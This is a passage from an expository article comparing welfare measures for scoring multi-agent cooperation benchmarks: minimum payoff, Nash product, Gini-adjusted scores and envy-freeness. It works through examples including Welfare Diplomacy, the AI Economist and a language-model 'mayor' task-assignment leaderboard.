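A third argument carries over better. Rawls believed that giving up one person's interests for a larger total treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that people are used as means when others exploit their bodies or abilities without proper concern for them, but not when they merely miss out on a resource they had no prior right to. The productive Clean Up group looks exploitative by that definition, because its two poorest members did nearly all the cleaning. The case for scoring the minimum is strong there, but much weaker when an agent merely has an unlucky role and the others' gains don't make it worse off. Both situations can produce the same payoff profile.

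A designer can also give the worst-off agent strong priority without making it absolute. Fan and colleagues treat the minimum as the extreme case of a family of averages, which in standard form are

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $v_i$ is agent i's payoff. With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean, as p approaches 0 it becomes root Nash welfare, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Team D scores 10 for every p. Team C scores 12.3 at p = 1, 10.8 at p = −1 and 10.1 at p = −2, and falls behind D only at around p = −2.2. So a measure can give the lowest payoff a lot of extra weight and still rank C above D.

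### The lowest observed payoff is usually too low

Even a designer who gives absolute priority to the worst-off agent has to estimate the minimum welfare from a limited number of episodes. The estimate tends to be too low because the agent with the lowest observed average is often just the one with the worst luck.

Suppose n agents have the same true mean payoff μ, and the estimate of each agent's mean has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The expected value of the lowest estimate is then $\mu - c_n s$, where $c_n$ depends only on the number of agents. For seven agents, $c_n$ is about 1.35. If their true mean is 10 and s is 2, the expected minimum score is 7.3, although no agent's true mean is below 10.

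The shortfall grows with the size of the group, which distorts comparisons. With the same mean and noise, the expected score is 8.3 for a group of three but only 6.3 for a group of 20. A researcher might conclude that cooperation breaks down in larger groups, when the score fell only because more agents had a chance to be unlucky. The group of 20 would need almost five times as many episodes to have the same shortfall as the group of three.

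The bias is also largest for equal teams, which the minimum is supposed to reward. With s = 2, team D's expected score drops from 10 to 8.3. Team A's stays close to 3, because its poorest member is so far behind that noise rarely changes who comes last.

Agents in the same episode affect each other, so their noise may be correlated. If every pair has correlation ρ, the shortfall is $c_n s\sqrt{1-\rho}$. It shrinks when agents tend to have good and bad episodes together, and grows when one agent tends to do well as another does badly.

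Running more episodes reduces the shortfall, provided the researcher averages each agent's payoffs before taking the minimum. The noise s is the standard deviation of a single episode's payoff divided by the square root of the number of episodes. With seven agents and five episodes, the number Mukobi and colleagues played per model, the shortfall is 0.60 of the single-episode standard deviation. With 50 episodes it is 0.19. The researcher can also use half the episodes to find the worst-off agent and the other half to estimate its payoff. This removes the downward bias, but the estimate will be somewhat too high on average if the researcher sometimes picks the wrong agent from the first half.

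Researchers can also score the average of the lowest fifth of agents. This table gives the expected shortfall for both measures, in multiples of s, when all agents have the same true mean:

| Number of agents | Lowest agent | Lowest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.39 |

The shortfall for the lowest fifth never exceeds 1.40, however large the group, so comparisons between groups of 10 and 100 become much fairer. But this measure loses the minimum's attractive guarantee that every agent gets at least the reported score. In a group of 20, the lowest four agents can average 10 points when three of them get 13 and the other gets 1.

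## The case for the Nash product

The sum and the minimum both treat one agent's points as equivalent to another's. But game designers often set each role's points arbitrarily. A designer who gives a harvester 1 point per apple and a cleaner 10 points per stretch of river could just as well have chosen 10 and 1. The Nash product ranks teams in the same order either way. It also comes from a theory of what rational agents would agree to.

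### Nash's axioms

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who can cooperate in several ways and must agree on one. If they fail to agree, each gets a disagreement payoff. The payoffs are utilities inferred from choices among gambles, as in Harsanyi's arguments, so they have no natural zero or unit. Nash sets each person's zero at the disagreement point and does not fix a unit. He also lets them agree on lotteries, which makes the set of available payoffs convex, meaning that any mixture of two available outcomes is also available.

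Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states Nash's conditions in their modern form:

- Pareto optimality: no available alternative makes one person better off without hurting the other.
- Symmetry: if the available payoffs look the same from both sides, both people get the same.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one person's utility doesn't change the agreement.
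- Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the agreed one remains, the agreement stands.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions, which is to choose the outcome with the highest product of gains.

The example of the two agents who share 12 units of fuel shows how the proof works. The first earns 1 point per unit and the second half a point, so the product is highest when each gets six units, for payoffs of (6, 3). Dividing the first agent's payoff by 6 and the second's by 3 rescales these payoffs to (1, 1), and every way of sharing out all the fuel gives rescaled payoffs that add up to 2. Swapping the agents leaves the rescaled problem unchanged, so symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1, 1). By scale invariance, the solution in the original units is (6, 3).

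Most sets of payoffs don't become symmetric when rescaled, so Nash also needs contraction independence. Once rescaling puts the largest product at (1, 1), no available point can have a total above 2. If one did, the two people could mix a little of it with (1, 1) and get a product above 1. The whole set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose points total at most 2. The solution of the larger set is (1, 1), and by contraction independence it stays the solution when the extra points are removed.

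Nash's example shows how the product trades off the total gain against the minimum gain. Bill and Jack can barter their possessions but have no money. With Nash's numbers, the product is highest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be (14, 4), which has a higher total but a product of 56. If he added a box, they would be (8, 6), which has a higher minimum but a product of 48.

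Contraction independence is the most controversial of the conditions. Suppose two agents can divide 12 points, and Nash's rule gives them 6 each. If a new regulation then caps the second agent at 6, Nash's rule still gives (6, 6), although the second agent now receives its maximum and the first only half of its own. A rival rule by Kalai and the mathematician Meir Smorodinsky takes these maximums into account and gives (8, 4). However, the objection applies to every score in the table of five teams. Choosing the outcome with the highest sum or minimum also satisfies contraction independence, because removing an option doesn't change the scores of the others.

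One concern is that Nash's rule favours the less risk-averse bargainer. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff t between 0 and 1. If the EU's payoff is 1 − t and the candidate's is t, the product is highest at a tariff of one half. If the candidate is more risk-averse, so that its payoff is the square root of t, the tariff drops to one third, which is better for the EU. This makes sense as a prediction, since a party that fears a breakdown will concede more, but it is less attractive as a standard of fairness. Kıbrıs distinguishes these two readings of a bargaining rule and attributes the predictive one to Nash, whereas a benchmark that scores teams by the product uses it as a standard.

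### Changing one agent's units

Scale invariance is the condition that matters most for benchmarks, and it is easy to verify. Let $v_i$ be agent i's payoff and $d_i$ its disagreement point. If a designer multiplies everything the first agent can earn by c, its gain also grows by a factor of c, and the product becomes

$$c(v_1-d_1)(v_2-d_2)(v_3-d_3)$$

Every team's product grows by the same factor, so the ranking stands.

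The other scores don't have this property. If the first role's payoffs were ten times as large, teams A to E would have payoffs of (360, 9, 3), (20, 22, 22), (70, 14, 16), (100, 10, 10) and (10, 1, 1). B would replace D as the winner on the minimum, and A would replace B as the winner on the Gini-adjusted score. A would still win on the sum, but D would move from fourth place to second. The product would still rank the teams C, D, A, B, E.

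Fan and colleagues point out that designers who train a system on the Nash product don't need to tune the relative sizes of different users' rewards. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) applies the same idea to the price of anarchy, which compares the best achievable welfare with the welfare of the worst equilibrium. In one of its examples, rescaling one player's payoffs changes this measure if welfare is the sum, but not if it is the Nash product.

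The Nash product's scale invariance holds only within a single game. If a researcher averages root Nash welfare over a suite of games, the games with larger payoffs count for more. Multiplying the games' scores together would fix that, but a zero in one game would make the overall score zero, regardless of the results in the others.

### Proportional fairness

The product rewards percentage gains. In team B, one more point for the member who earns 2 raises the product by 50%, while one more point for a member who earns 22 raises it by 4.5%. This leads to a property called proportional fairness.

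Let $g^*$ be the list of gains with the highest product in a convex set, and let $g$ be any other available list. Because the set is convex, the agents can move a small fraction of the way from $g^*$ to $g$. Moving a fraction t of the way changes the logarithm of the product by approximately t times the sum of the percentage changes. If that sum were positive, a small enough move would raise the product, which is impossible because $g^*$ already has the highest one. Therefore

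$$\sum_i \frac{g_i - g_i^*}{g_i^*} \le 0$$

A division is proportionally fair if no available alternative brings percentage gains that outweigh the percentage losses. In the fuel example, starting from the (6, 3) division, moving one unit of fuel from either agent to the other raises one payoff by a sixth and lowers the other by a sixth. Kalai's solution of (4, 4) is not proportionally fair, because moving to (6, 3) raises one payoff by 50% and lowers the other by 25%.

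The derivation fails if the agents can't mix outcomes. Team C has the highest product of the five teams, but moving from C's payoffs to A's would change them by +414%, −36% and −81%, which add up to +297%. A group of agents that could play both ways could therefore get a higher product than either team. If it played like A in a fifth of its episodes and like C in the rest, its average payoffs would be (12.8, 13, 13.4), with a product of about 2,230 compared with C's 1,568.

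*Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) greatly strengthens the link between the product and fairness. It studies how to divide items that can't be split, such as places on a course, among agents who value a bundle at the total value of its items. An allocation is envy-free up to k goods if any agent's envy of another would disappear after removing at most k items from the other's bundle. Researchers already knew that maximising the Nash product guarantees this with k = 1, provided that some allocation gives everyone a positive payoff. The paper proves that no other rule that maximises a continuous and strictly increasing function of the payoffs can guarantee envy-freeness up to k goods for any fixed k, however large. The same is true of a weaker guarantee, that each agent would reach its proportional share if it received k more items.

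Their proof uses many identical items, which these guarantees force a rule to divide almost evenly. The rule's welfare function therefore can't rank a change as an improvement if its percentage gains and losses cancel out, and only functions of the product have this property. The other scores fail even in simple cases. Suppose there are 99 identical items, each worth 1 point to one agent and 2 points to another. The sum is highest when the second agent gets everything. The minimum is highest when the first agent gets 66 items and the second gets 33, so the second would envy the first until 33 items were removed from the first agent's share. The product is highest when one agent gets 50 items and the other gets 49.

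This is an impressive result for dividing goods, but in most cooperation benchmarks the agents don't divide a fixed stock. In Clean Up, the number of apples depends on how the agents behave, and dividing them equally could still be unfair to whoever cleaned the river.

### Between the sum and the minimum

Root Nash welfare is the limit, as p approaches 0, of the family of averages $M_p$, which runs from the mean to the minimum. A limit is needed because setting p = 0 would mean dividing by zero. When p is close to 0, $v^p$ is approximately $1 + p \ln v$, so the mean of these terms is approximately 1 plus p times the mean logarithm. Raising that to the power 1/p gives, in the limit, the exponential of the mean logarithm, which is the n-th root of the product.

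The table gives the averages for teams A to D:

| Team | p = 1 (mean) | p = ½ | p → 0 (root Nash) | p = −1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.0 | 12.8 | 9.9 | 6.4 | 3 |
| B | 15.3 | 12.9 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 2 |
| C | 12.3 | 12.0 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 7 |
| D | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 |

Each team leads at some value of p. Team C leads at every value from −2 to 0.3, so its win on the Nash product (p = 0) doesn't depend on setting p to exactly zero.

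Being a compromise between two extremes is a weak argument for the Nash product, because infinitely many other averages are too. *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) describes a set of axioms that only this family of averages satisfies. One axiom is that multiplying all agents' payoffs by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. The Nash product is the only member whose ranking also stays the same when each agent's payoffs are multiplied by a different factor. In *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores*, Eckart, Psomas and Verma (2024) suggest this property as a possible reason for its unusual fairness. The case for the Nash product (p = 0) over, say, p = −1 therefore depends largely on whether the agents' units are arbitrary. If all payoffs are in dollars, a designer may reasonably prefer another value of p.

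### Welfare Diplomacy

Welfare Diplomacy is the best-known cooperation benchmark that uses the Nash product as its main score. In this version of the board game Diplomacy, countries earn points for supply centres they hold without military units. Mukobi and colleagues considered simpler ways of making the game cooperative, such as scoring each player by the square root of its number of centres, but players could then do well by occupying the neutral centres and staying put. The chosen rule also requires players to agree on when to disarm, in a way that doesn't tempt anybody to attack.

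They analysed this problem in a simplified game with at least six players. Every player is better off under plans in which everybody disarms earlier, and all of these plans are Nash equilibria, with one exception near the end of the game. However, earlier disarmament is harder to sustain. Nobody has time to exploit disarmament in the last winter, but if everyone disarms in the first winter, the players need to be able to rearm and jointly punish anyone who starts taking undefended centres.

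The scoring rule suits the Nash product because a player can't keep more units than it has centres after the winter adjustments, so its points are never negative. With disagreement points of zero, every game therefore has a valid score. The script that sets the benchmark's upper bound gives six countries five of the 34 centres each and Italy four, and disbands all units at the end of the first year. The root Nash score is

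$$(5^6 \times 4)^{1/7} \approx 4.84$$

and the mean is 34/7, or about 4.86. The two measures are almost the same when payoffs are almost equal. But if Italy got nothing and the others shared its four centres, the mean would still be 4.86 and the Nash score would be zero.

Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. A root Nash score of 2 could mean that all seven countries earned 2 points a year, or that six earned 5 and the seventh earned 0.008.

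Mukobi and colleagues tested six language models in 2023, all since superseded. GPT-4 scored highest and Claude Instant 1.2 lowest. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than a random policy, but many of the agents only matched it or did worse. Most of them reliably produced legal orders, so the low scores were mostly not due to misunderstanding the format. Games with more rounds of messages tended to have higher Nash welfare, and removing messages reduced it significantly.

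The test in which one player turned to conquest measured exploitability, which is how much a player can gain by abandoning the group's way of playing. The exploiter began as an ordinary GPT-4 player. Once the other players had ten or fewer units between them, or after three years, it switched to a policy trained for conquest in standard Diplomacy. When it had more than ten centres, or two years remained, it switched back to GPT-4 to disarm and collect points. Mukobi and colleagues compared its points with what the same country earned when nobody exploited anyone, and used the largest gain across the countries they tried as the measure of exploitability.

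The models that scored well on Nash welfare failed this test even against a single exploiter. The measured gain was smaller with two exploiters, because they had to share the conquered territory and the measure used the less successful one. These estimates are rough because each set of exploiters played only one game, but the weakness was also clear in the transcripts, where players disarmed next to obviously aggressive neighbours and didn't organise a joint defence.

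This is a reason to report exploitability alongside any welfare function, not to prefer the sum or the minimum, because no welfare function would have revealed it in self-play. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) proposes reporting the two together as a curve that gives the highest social welfare for each tolerated level of exploitability. In one of its experiments, raising the tolerated exploitability from 0 to 0.1 increased social welfare from 0.4 to 1.0.

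In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) had seven copies of gemma-4-31B play four-year games of Welfare Diplomacy, with some countries writing in English and others in German, French or Arabic. A translation system passed messages between the groups. Mean and Nash welfare both stayed fairly stable across languages and translators, while the numbers of failed orders and of clashes between units varied more. Measuring only welfare, with either score, would have missed much of the effect of translation.

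### Disagreement points

The Nash product doesn't depend on the agents' units, but it depends heavily on their disagreement points. The next table gives the products for the five teams under different assumptions:

| Team | All disagreement points at 0 | First role's point at 6 | 1 added to every payoff | 100 added to every payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 972 | 810 | 1,480 | 1,526,872 |
| B | 968 | No valid score | 1,587 | 1,518,168 |
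| C | 1,568 | 224 | 2,040 | 1,414,968 |
| D | 1,000 | 400 | 1,331 | 1,331,000 |
| E | 1 | No valid score | 8 | 1,030,301 |

If the agent in the first role could earn 6 points without cooperating (a disagreement point of 6), team A wins instead of C, because C's first member earns 7 and so gains only 1 from cooperating. Team B has no valid score because its first member would have earned more alone. A disagreement point slightly above 3 is enough to put A ahead of C.

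This sensitivity is appropriate if the disagreement points reflect what agents would actually earn without an agreement. An agent that could have earned 6 by itself has hardly benefited from a team in which it earns 7. But many games have no obvious disagreement point. Nash limited his analysis to situations in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so walking away has a definite result. In Diplomacy, a country that refuses to cooperate may be left in peace or invaded by three neighbours. Setting its disagreement point to zero is convenient, but a country that could defend its home centres with fewer units than centres would earn more than zero without any agreement. Agents may also be able to influence their own disagreement points strategically.

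GT-HarmBench (Cobben et al.) avoids the question by measuring each player's gain from the lowest payoff it could get anywhere in the game. No gain can then be negative, but the score depends on outcomes that nobody would choose. In the concert game, Bach gives (4, 1), Stravinsky gives (2, 2), and their products tie at 4. Adding the option of a disastrous evening, with a payoff of −10 for each player, would break the tie in Bach's favor even though both players would always reject that option. The products would become 14 × 11 = 154 for Bach and 12 × 12 = 144 for Stravinsky.

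### Zero and negative gains

A zero can be informative because it shows that at least one member gained nothing. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), a replication of an earlier benchmark, adds the Nash product and the minimum to its results to check that the models don't reach high totals by ganging up on one party. But if several teams each have one member who gains nothing, they all score zero, and the product can't rank them. The product is also sensitive to errors in estimating small gains. In team B, an error of half a point in the lowest payoff changes the product by 25%, while the same error in one of the other payoffs changes it by about 2%.

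The most common fix is to add a constant to every payoff. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), which reports the sum of payoffs for a bargaining game, notes that using Nash welfare would require making the payoffs strictly positive. Adding a constant makes them positive, but it is equivalent to lowering every disagreement point by the same amount, and it changes the ranking. With 100 added, the product ranks the five teams exactly as the sum does. This is because $\ln(K + v)$ is approximately $\ln K + v/K$ for a large constant $K$, so the logarithm of the product depends almost entirely on the sum of the payoffs.

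Much smaller constants also change the ranking. Adding 1 leaves team C first but reverses the order of D, A and B. Team B wins with any constant between about 3.6 and 56, and A wins from 57 upwards. A researcher could therefore make any of three teams come first just by choosing the constant.

Data won't necessarily reveal the right constant. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) study how to train one policy on feedback from several groups that want different things. They infer each group's rewards from its choices between pairs of responses, and add a constant to all the rewards to keep them positive. The constant cancels out whenever someone compares two responses, so the choices contain no information about it. Yet Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that changing the constant may change which policy is optimal.

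Researchers sometimes add a very small constant instead, purely to separate scores near zero, as Mukobi and colleagues did when they compared prompts for one of the weaker models. The constant hardly affects teams in which everyone does well, but it makes the scores of other teams largely arbitrary. Suppose six Diplomacy players earn 5 points a year and the seventh earns nothing. Adding a constant to each player's score, taking the root Nash score and subtracting the constant again gives 1.07 with a constant of 0.0001, 2.05 with 0.01 and 3.65 with 1.

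Another option is to give a zero to any outcome that leaves somebody below their disagreement point. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a benchmark in which language models negotiate as buyers and sellers, gives zero to failed deals and to deals that are worse for one side than no deal. This prevents two negative gains from multiplying into a positive score. But it also gives the same score to a deal that leaves a buyer one cent worse off as to one that ruins them.

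A researcher who wants to avoid constants can rank outcomes by the number of agents with positive gains and break ties by the product of those gains. Theorists use a similar rule for dividing goods when some agents must receive nothing. The rule can rank teams that would otherwise all score zero, but it puts (0.01, 0.01, 0.01) above (0, 1000, 1000). Like leximin, it also produces only a ranking, so there is no score to average over games.

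## The case for penalising inequality or envy

A designer who wants to reward equal outcomes without letting one agent's zero reduce the whole team's score to zero can measure inequality directly and penalise the team for it. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient G. Unlike the minimum, it reflects the gaps between all the agents, and researchers can average the Gini-adjusted score over games.

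### From payoff gaps to rank weights

To find G, add up the payoff gaps over all pairs of agents, then divide by the number of agents times their total payoff:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i<j}|x_i-x_j|}{n\,(x_1+\dots+x_n)}$$

This is the earlier formula with each pair counted once. In team B, with payoffs of (2, 22, 22), the gaps are 20, 20 and 0, so G is 40/(3 × 46), or about 0.29. The mean payoff is 15.33, which makes the Gini-adjusted score 15.33 × 0.71, or about 10.89.

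Multiplying the mean by 1 − G may look arbitrary, but it produces the weighted average mentioned earlier. Call the three payoffs $x_1 \le x_2 \le x_3$. The gaps add up to $2(x_3 - x_1)$, because the middle payoff cancels out. The mean times G is this sum divided by $n^2 = 9$, so

$$\bar{x}(1-G) = \frac{x_1+x_2+x_3}{3} - \frac{2(x_3-x_1)}{9} = \frac{5x_1+3x_2+x_3}{9}$$

For n agents, the weight on the i-th poorest is $(2(n-i)+1)/n^2$.

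The weights can also be read as probabilities. Harsanyi's judge has an equal chance of being anyone in the group. Suppose the judge draws a position twice, possibly the same one both times, and must take the worse of the two. The poorest of three agents comes up at least once with probability 1 − (2/3)², or 5/9. The richest agent's payoff counts only if the judge draws that agent both times, which has probability 1/9. The Gini-adjusted score is therefore this judge's expected payoff. With one draw, the expected payoff is the mean, and as the number of draws grows, it approaches the minimum. Two draws is a fairly mild penalty, and team B's first place depends on it. With three draws, D comes first with 10, followed by C with 9.1, B with 7.9 and A with 5.8.

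Sen proposed the Gini adjustment in 1976 for comparing national incomes. A country's total income counts a dollar the same whoever receives it. Sen wanted a poor person's dollar to count for more, but it is hard to say how quickly the value of a dollar falls as income rises. He therefore based the weights only on people's income ranks, with weights rising in equal steps from the richest person to the poorest. One defence of this is that people's deprivation depends partly on how many others have more than they do.

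The Gini-adjusted score weights payoffs by rank, regardless of the distances between them. Team B's poorest member is 20 points behind the others, but its payoff would have the same weight if it were one point behind. The poorest agent's weight is also never more than twice the average, so one agent's payoff has little effect on the score in a large group. If 99 agents earn 10 each and one earns nothing, the Gini-adjusted score is 9.8, while the minimum and the Nash product are both zero. A designer who worries about one neglected agent in a large group should therefore not rely on the Gini-adjusted score.

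### Why 1 − G is not enough

Some researchers report 1 − G by itself as a measure of fairness. It is 0.54 for team A, 0.71 for B, 0.84 for C, and 1 for both D and E. D and E score the same because multiplying everyone's payoff by the same number leaves G unchanged. E also scores higher than C, although every member of C earns at least seven times as much as each member of E.

The value of 1 − G can also fall after a Pareto improvement. If one member of team D goes from 10 to 40 and the others stay at 10, 1 − G drops from 1 to 0.67, so it is useful only alongside a measure of how much the agents earned. The Gini-adjusted score rises from 10 to 13.3 in the same case, because it gives every agent's payoff a positive weight.

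### Negative payoffs, zero totals and small groups

G is also unreliable when payoffs can be negative. If everyone in team A earned 10 points less, the payoffs would be (26, −1, −7) and G would be 1.22, above its supposed maximum of 1. If everyone earned 16 less, the total would be zero and G would be undefined. If everyone earned 20 less, the total would be negative and so would G.

The Gini-adjusted score still works when payoffs are negative or sum to zero, provided the researcher computes it as a weighted average of the ranked payoffs. Taking 16 points from each member of team A lowers its score by 16, from 8.67 to −7.33. Software that computes G first needs a special rule for a zero total, and a common choice is to set G to zero. That rule makes sense if nobody received anything, but it would also treat (20, −7, −13) as perfectly equal.

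The maximum of G for n agents is (n − 1)/n, which it reaches when one agent has everything. It therefore can't exceed 0.5 for two agents or 0.67 for three, so a value of 0.5 is the worst possible result for a pair but a middling one for a group of a hundred. Researchers who compare groups of different sizes can multiply G by n/(n − 1) so that the maximum is always 1.

Noise makes equal teams look unequal. Suppose the estimates of team D's three mean payoffs have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Its expected Gini-adjusted score is then 9.2 instead of 10. The bias is larger for the minimum, which has an expected value of 8.3. The bias in the Gini-adjusted score levels off as groups grow, and for a very large group with the same mean and noise, the expected score is about 8.9.

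### The AI Economist

An early system that accounted for inequality in its objective came from research on taxes. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) simulates a small economy in which four agents collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. Each house earns its builder between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on their skill. The agents learn by trial and error to earn coins with as little labour as possible, and without taxes their incomes are very unequal.

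A fifth learner, the planner, sets the taxes. An episode has ten tax periods, and at the start of each one the planner chooses a rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the period, the simulation collects the taxes and shares out the revenue equally. The planner's reward is the increase in

$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{n-1}\,G\right) \times \text{total coins}$$

where the first factor is called equality and the second productivity. The planner's taxes beat the strongest alternative, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, by 16% on this measure. Compared with no taxes, equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower, so their product was about 31% higher. Full redistribution did much worse, because the agents had little reason to work.

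Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) report in a later version of *The AI Economist* that the planner beat the Saez formula by more than 12% with four agents and by 8.6% with ten. They also tried a different objective, a sum of the agents' utilities that gives more weight to those with less money. The Saez formula always did better than the US federal tax schedule on that measure, but the federal schedule often did better on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents.

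The factor n/(n − 1) corrects for group size, but it also removes the richest agent's payoff from the score. With three agents, the whole expression simplifies to $2x_1 + x_2$, so Team A scores 15 and would still score 15 if its richest member earned 1,000. The same happens in groups of any size, because the correction amounts to requiring the two draws to pick different agents, and the richest agent can never be the worse-off of the two. The corrected score therefore fails the Pareto test in the same way as the minimum does.

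Another weakness is that the score counts coins but not labour, even though the agents dislike labour. In an example from the 2021 version, the most skilled agent earned the most and also worked the most. Part of its extra income paid for extra work, but the equality measure counts all of the extra income as inequality.

### The Social Welfare Function benchmark

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent benchmark that uses a similar product to test language models. The model being tested acts as the mayor of a small town and assigns work to twelve residents, which are smaller language models of very different abilities. The work consists of maths problems and research questions. Residents earn a commission for each task they get, whether or not they answer correctly. If an answer is wrong, the mayor can give the task to another resident.

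There are 63 sequences of 50 tasks. Each sequence groups tasks on which the same residents tend to do well, so the mayor always faces the same conflict between using the best workers and spreading the work around. The score is

$$(1-G) \times \frac{\text{tasks solved}}{\text{cost}}$$

Here G measures inequality in the number of tasks each resident received. The cost of an answer is its length divided by the speed of the model that wrote it. The mayor's instructions are to be fair and efficient, and after every assignment it receives the current values of G and the return on cost.

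Shi and colleagues tested 20 language models, all now at least a year old, and four simple rules. This table gives a selection, in which the scores are not exact products of the other columns, presumably because they are averages over the 63 sequences:

| Who assigns the tasks | 1 − G | Return on cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: one of the residents with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
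| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Rule: random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Grok-4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Two of the rules beat every model, and random choice beat 15 of the 20. If k of n agents share everything equally and the rest get nothing, 1 − G is k/n. The second rule is therefore about as unequal as a town in which three of the twelve residents split all the work equally, and GPT-5-High is about as unequal as a town in which five do.

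Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, meaning that they put productivity ahead of equality. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the conference version, repeats this conclusion. The numbers only partly support it. A mayor who cared only about productivity could have had a return of 122, but no model got above 70. Grok-4 did worse than the fewest-tasks rule on both equality and productivity, which no set of priorities can explain.

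A better explanation is that many models misjudged the residents. At the start, the mayor sees each resident's results on standard tests. Grok-4's assignments correlated strongly with these results (a rank correlation of 0.88) but only weakly with the residents' actual returns (0.26). For DeepSeek-V3-0324, the correlations were 0.56 with test results and 0.76 with returns. Much of the inequality may therefore have come from trusting the wrong workers. The models' priorities had some influence too, since promising rewards for equality or threatening penalties for inequality raised 1 − G by 0.08 on average, though it also reduced productivity somewhat.

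The score is also questionable because it multiplies inequality in tasks received by the average of tasks solved per unit of cost. It therefore isn't a weighted average of anyone's payoffs, and Sen's argument for rank weights doesn't apply to it. The results also depend heavily on the details of the formula. Even though a group of twelve is not especially small, the AI Economist's correction for group size would give the rule that favours the best workers a score of only about 22, below random choice at about 27.

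### Envy in fair division

G compares one agent's payoff with another's, so it assumes that a point is worth the same to both. In research on fair division, the economist Duncan Foley proposed a test without this assumption in 1967: "Ask each person to imagine changing places with every other". The allocation passes if nobody wants to change places. The economist Hal Varian helped make a simpler version standard, in which an allocation is envy-free if no agent prefers another agent's bundle (whatever that agent received) to its own.

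*Fairness and externalities* (Velez, 2016) credits the no-envy test with avoiding controversial comparisons between people's utilities. Each agent compares two bundles using only its own valuation. Suppose one agent values a pile of apples at 10 and a pile of wood at 4, while a second values the apples at 2 and the wood at 3. If the first gets the apples and the second gets the wood, their payoffs are 10 and 3, but neither wants to swap. Multiplying the second agent's values by 100 would change the payoff gap from 7 in the first agent's favour to 290 in the second's, but there would still be no envy.

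An agent can also envy another when their payoffs are equal. Suppose the first agent values the wood at 5 and the apples at 9, and the second values the apples at 5 and the wood at 1. If the first gets the wood and the second gets the apples, both have a payoff of 5, yet the first would rather have the apples. Equal payoffs and freedom from envy are therefore separate standards. Hosseini and Khanna (2025) treat them separately in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, which tests how language models divide resources, and use the standard term "equitability" for equal payoffs.

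### What counts as a bundle in a game

Most cooperation benchmarks don't give agents bundles of goods, so a designer who wants to measure envy has to decide what counts as an agent's bundle. Velez's model helps because it covers jobs as well as goods. In one of his examples, a manager gives each employee one task and a salary, and an employee envies a colleague if they would rather have the colleague's task and salary than their own. By analogy, an agent's bundle in a game would be its role, the work that comes with that role, and whatever the agent collects in it.

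An agent's tastes are not part of its bundle, so it can get a lower payoff than another agent without envying that agent. In the concert game, two players who go to Bach together get 4 and 1. Their seats are equally good, so the player who gets 1 would gain nothing by swapping and does not envy the other, despite preferring a different concert. A payoff-gap measure records a gap of 3 and ranks the Stravinsky evening higher, while envy-freeness favours neither concert.

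A test for envy can't detect an unfair division of labour unless the reward function accounts for effort. Suppose two agents in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, eat 300 apples each, but one of them does all the cleaning. If the reward function counts only apples, their rewards are equal and neither has reason to envy the other. If it also subtracts something for the effort of cleaning, the cleaner would prefer to change places.

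Envy is harder to define when agents affect each other, as they do in almost every mixed-motive game. Velez argues for Foley's original wording, under which each agent should compare the current situation with one in which it has swapped with another agent and everything else is the same. He rejects an alternative by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, under which an agent compares everyone having its own bundle with everyone having the other agent's. In Clean Up, an agent using Kolm's version would compare a group in which everybody cleans with one in which nobody does, which reveals little about whether the current division of work is fair.

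Whether one agent envies another can be ambiguous in a game, because swapping their roles may change the rewards. A harvester's apples depend on how well someone else cleans the river. A cleaner may want the harvester's place if the river would stay as clean as it is now, but not if the harvester would clean it badly. Researchers could replay the game with the two agents' roles exchanged, but the result would then reflect the agents' skills as well as the fairness of the division.

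Envy-freeness also has limits as a score. It is a yes-or-no test, and adding up how strongly each agent envies the others would require the comparison between agents that the test was meant to avoid, although counting the pairs in which one agent envies another would not. Some envy may be unavoidable. If two agents care only about their roles and both want the same one, one of them will always envy the other, and no payment can fix it. A team that wastes everything can also be free of envy, which is why Varian called an allocation fair only if it was also efficient.

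### Inequity aversion

In research on games, "envy" has another meaning, which comes from a theory of how people react to unequal payoffs. Fehr and Schmidt proposed the theory in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* to explain results such as those of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but in experiments people often reject low offers. Most proposers offer between 40% and 50% of the sum, and almost nobody offers less than 20%.

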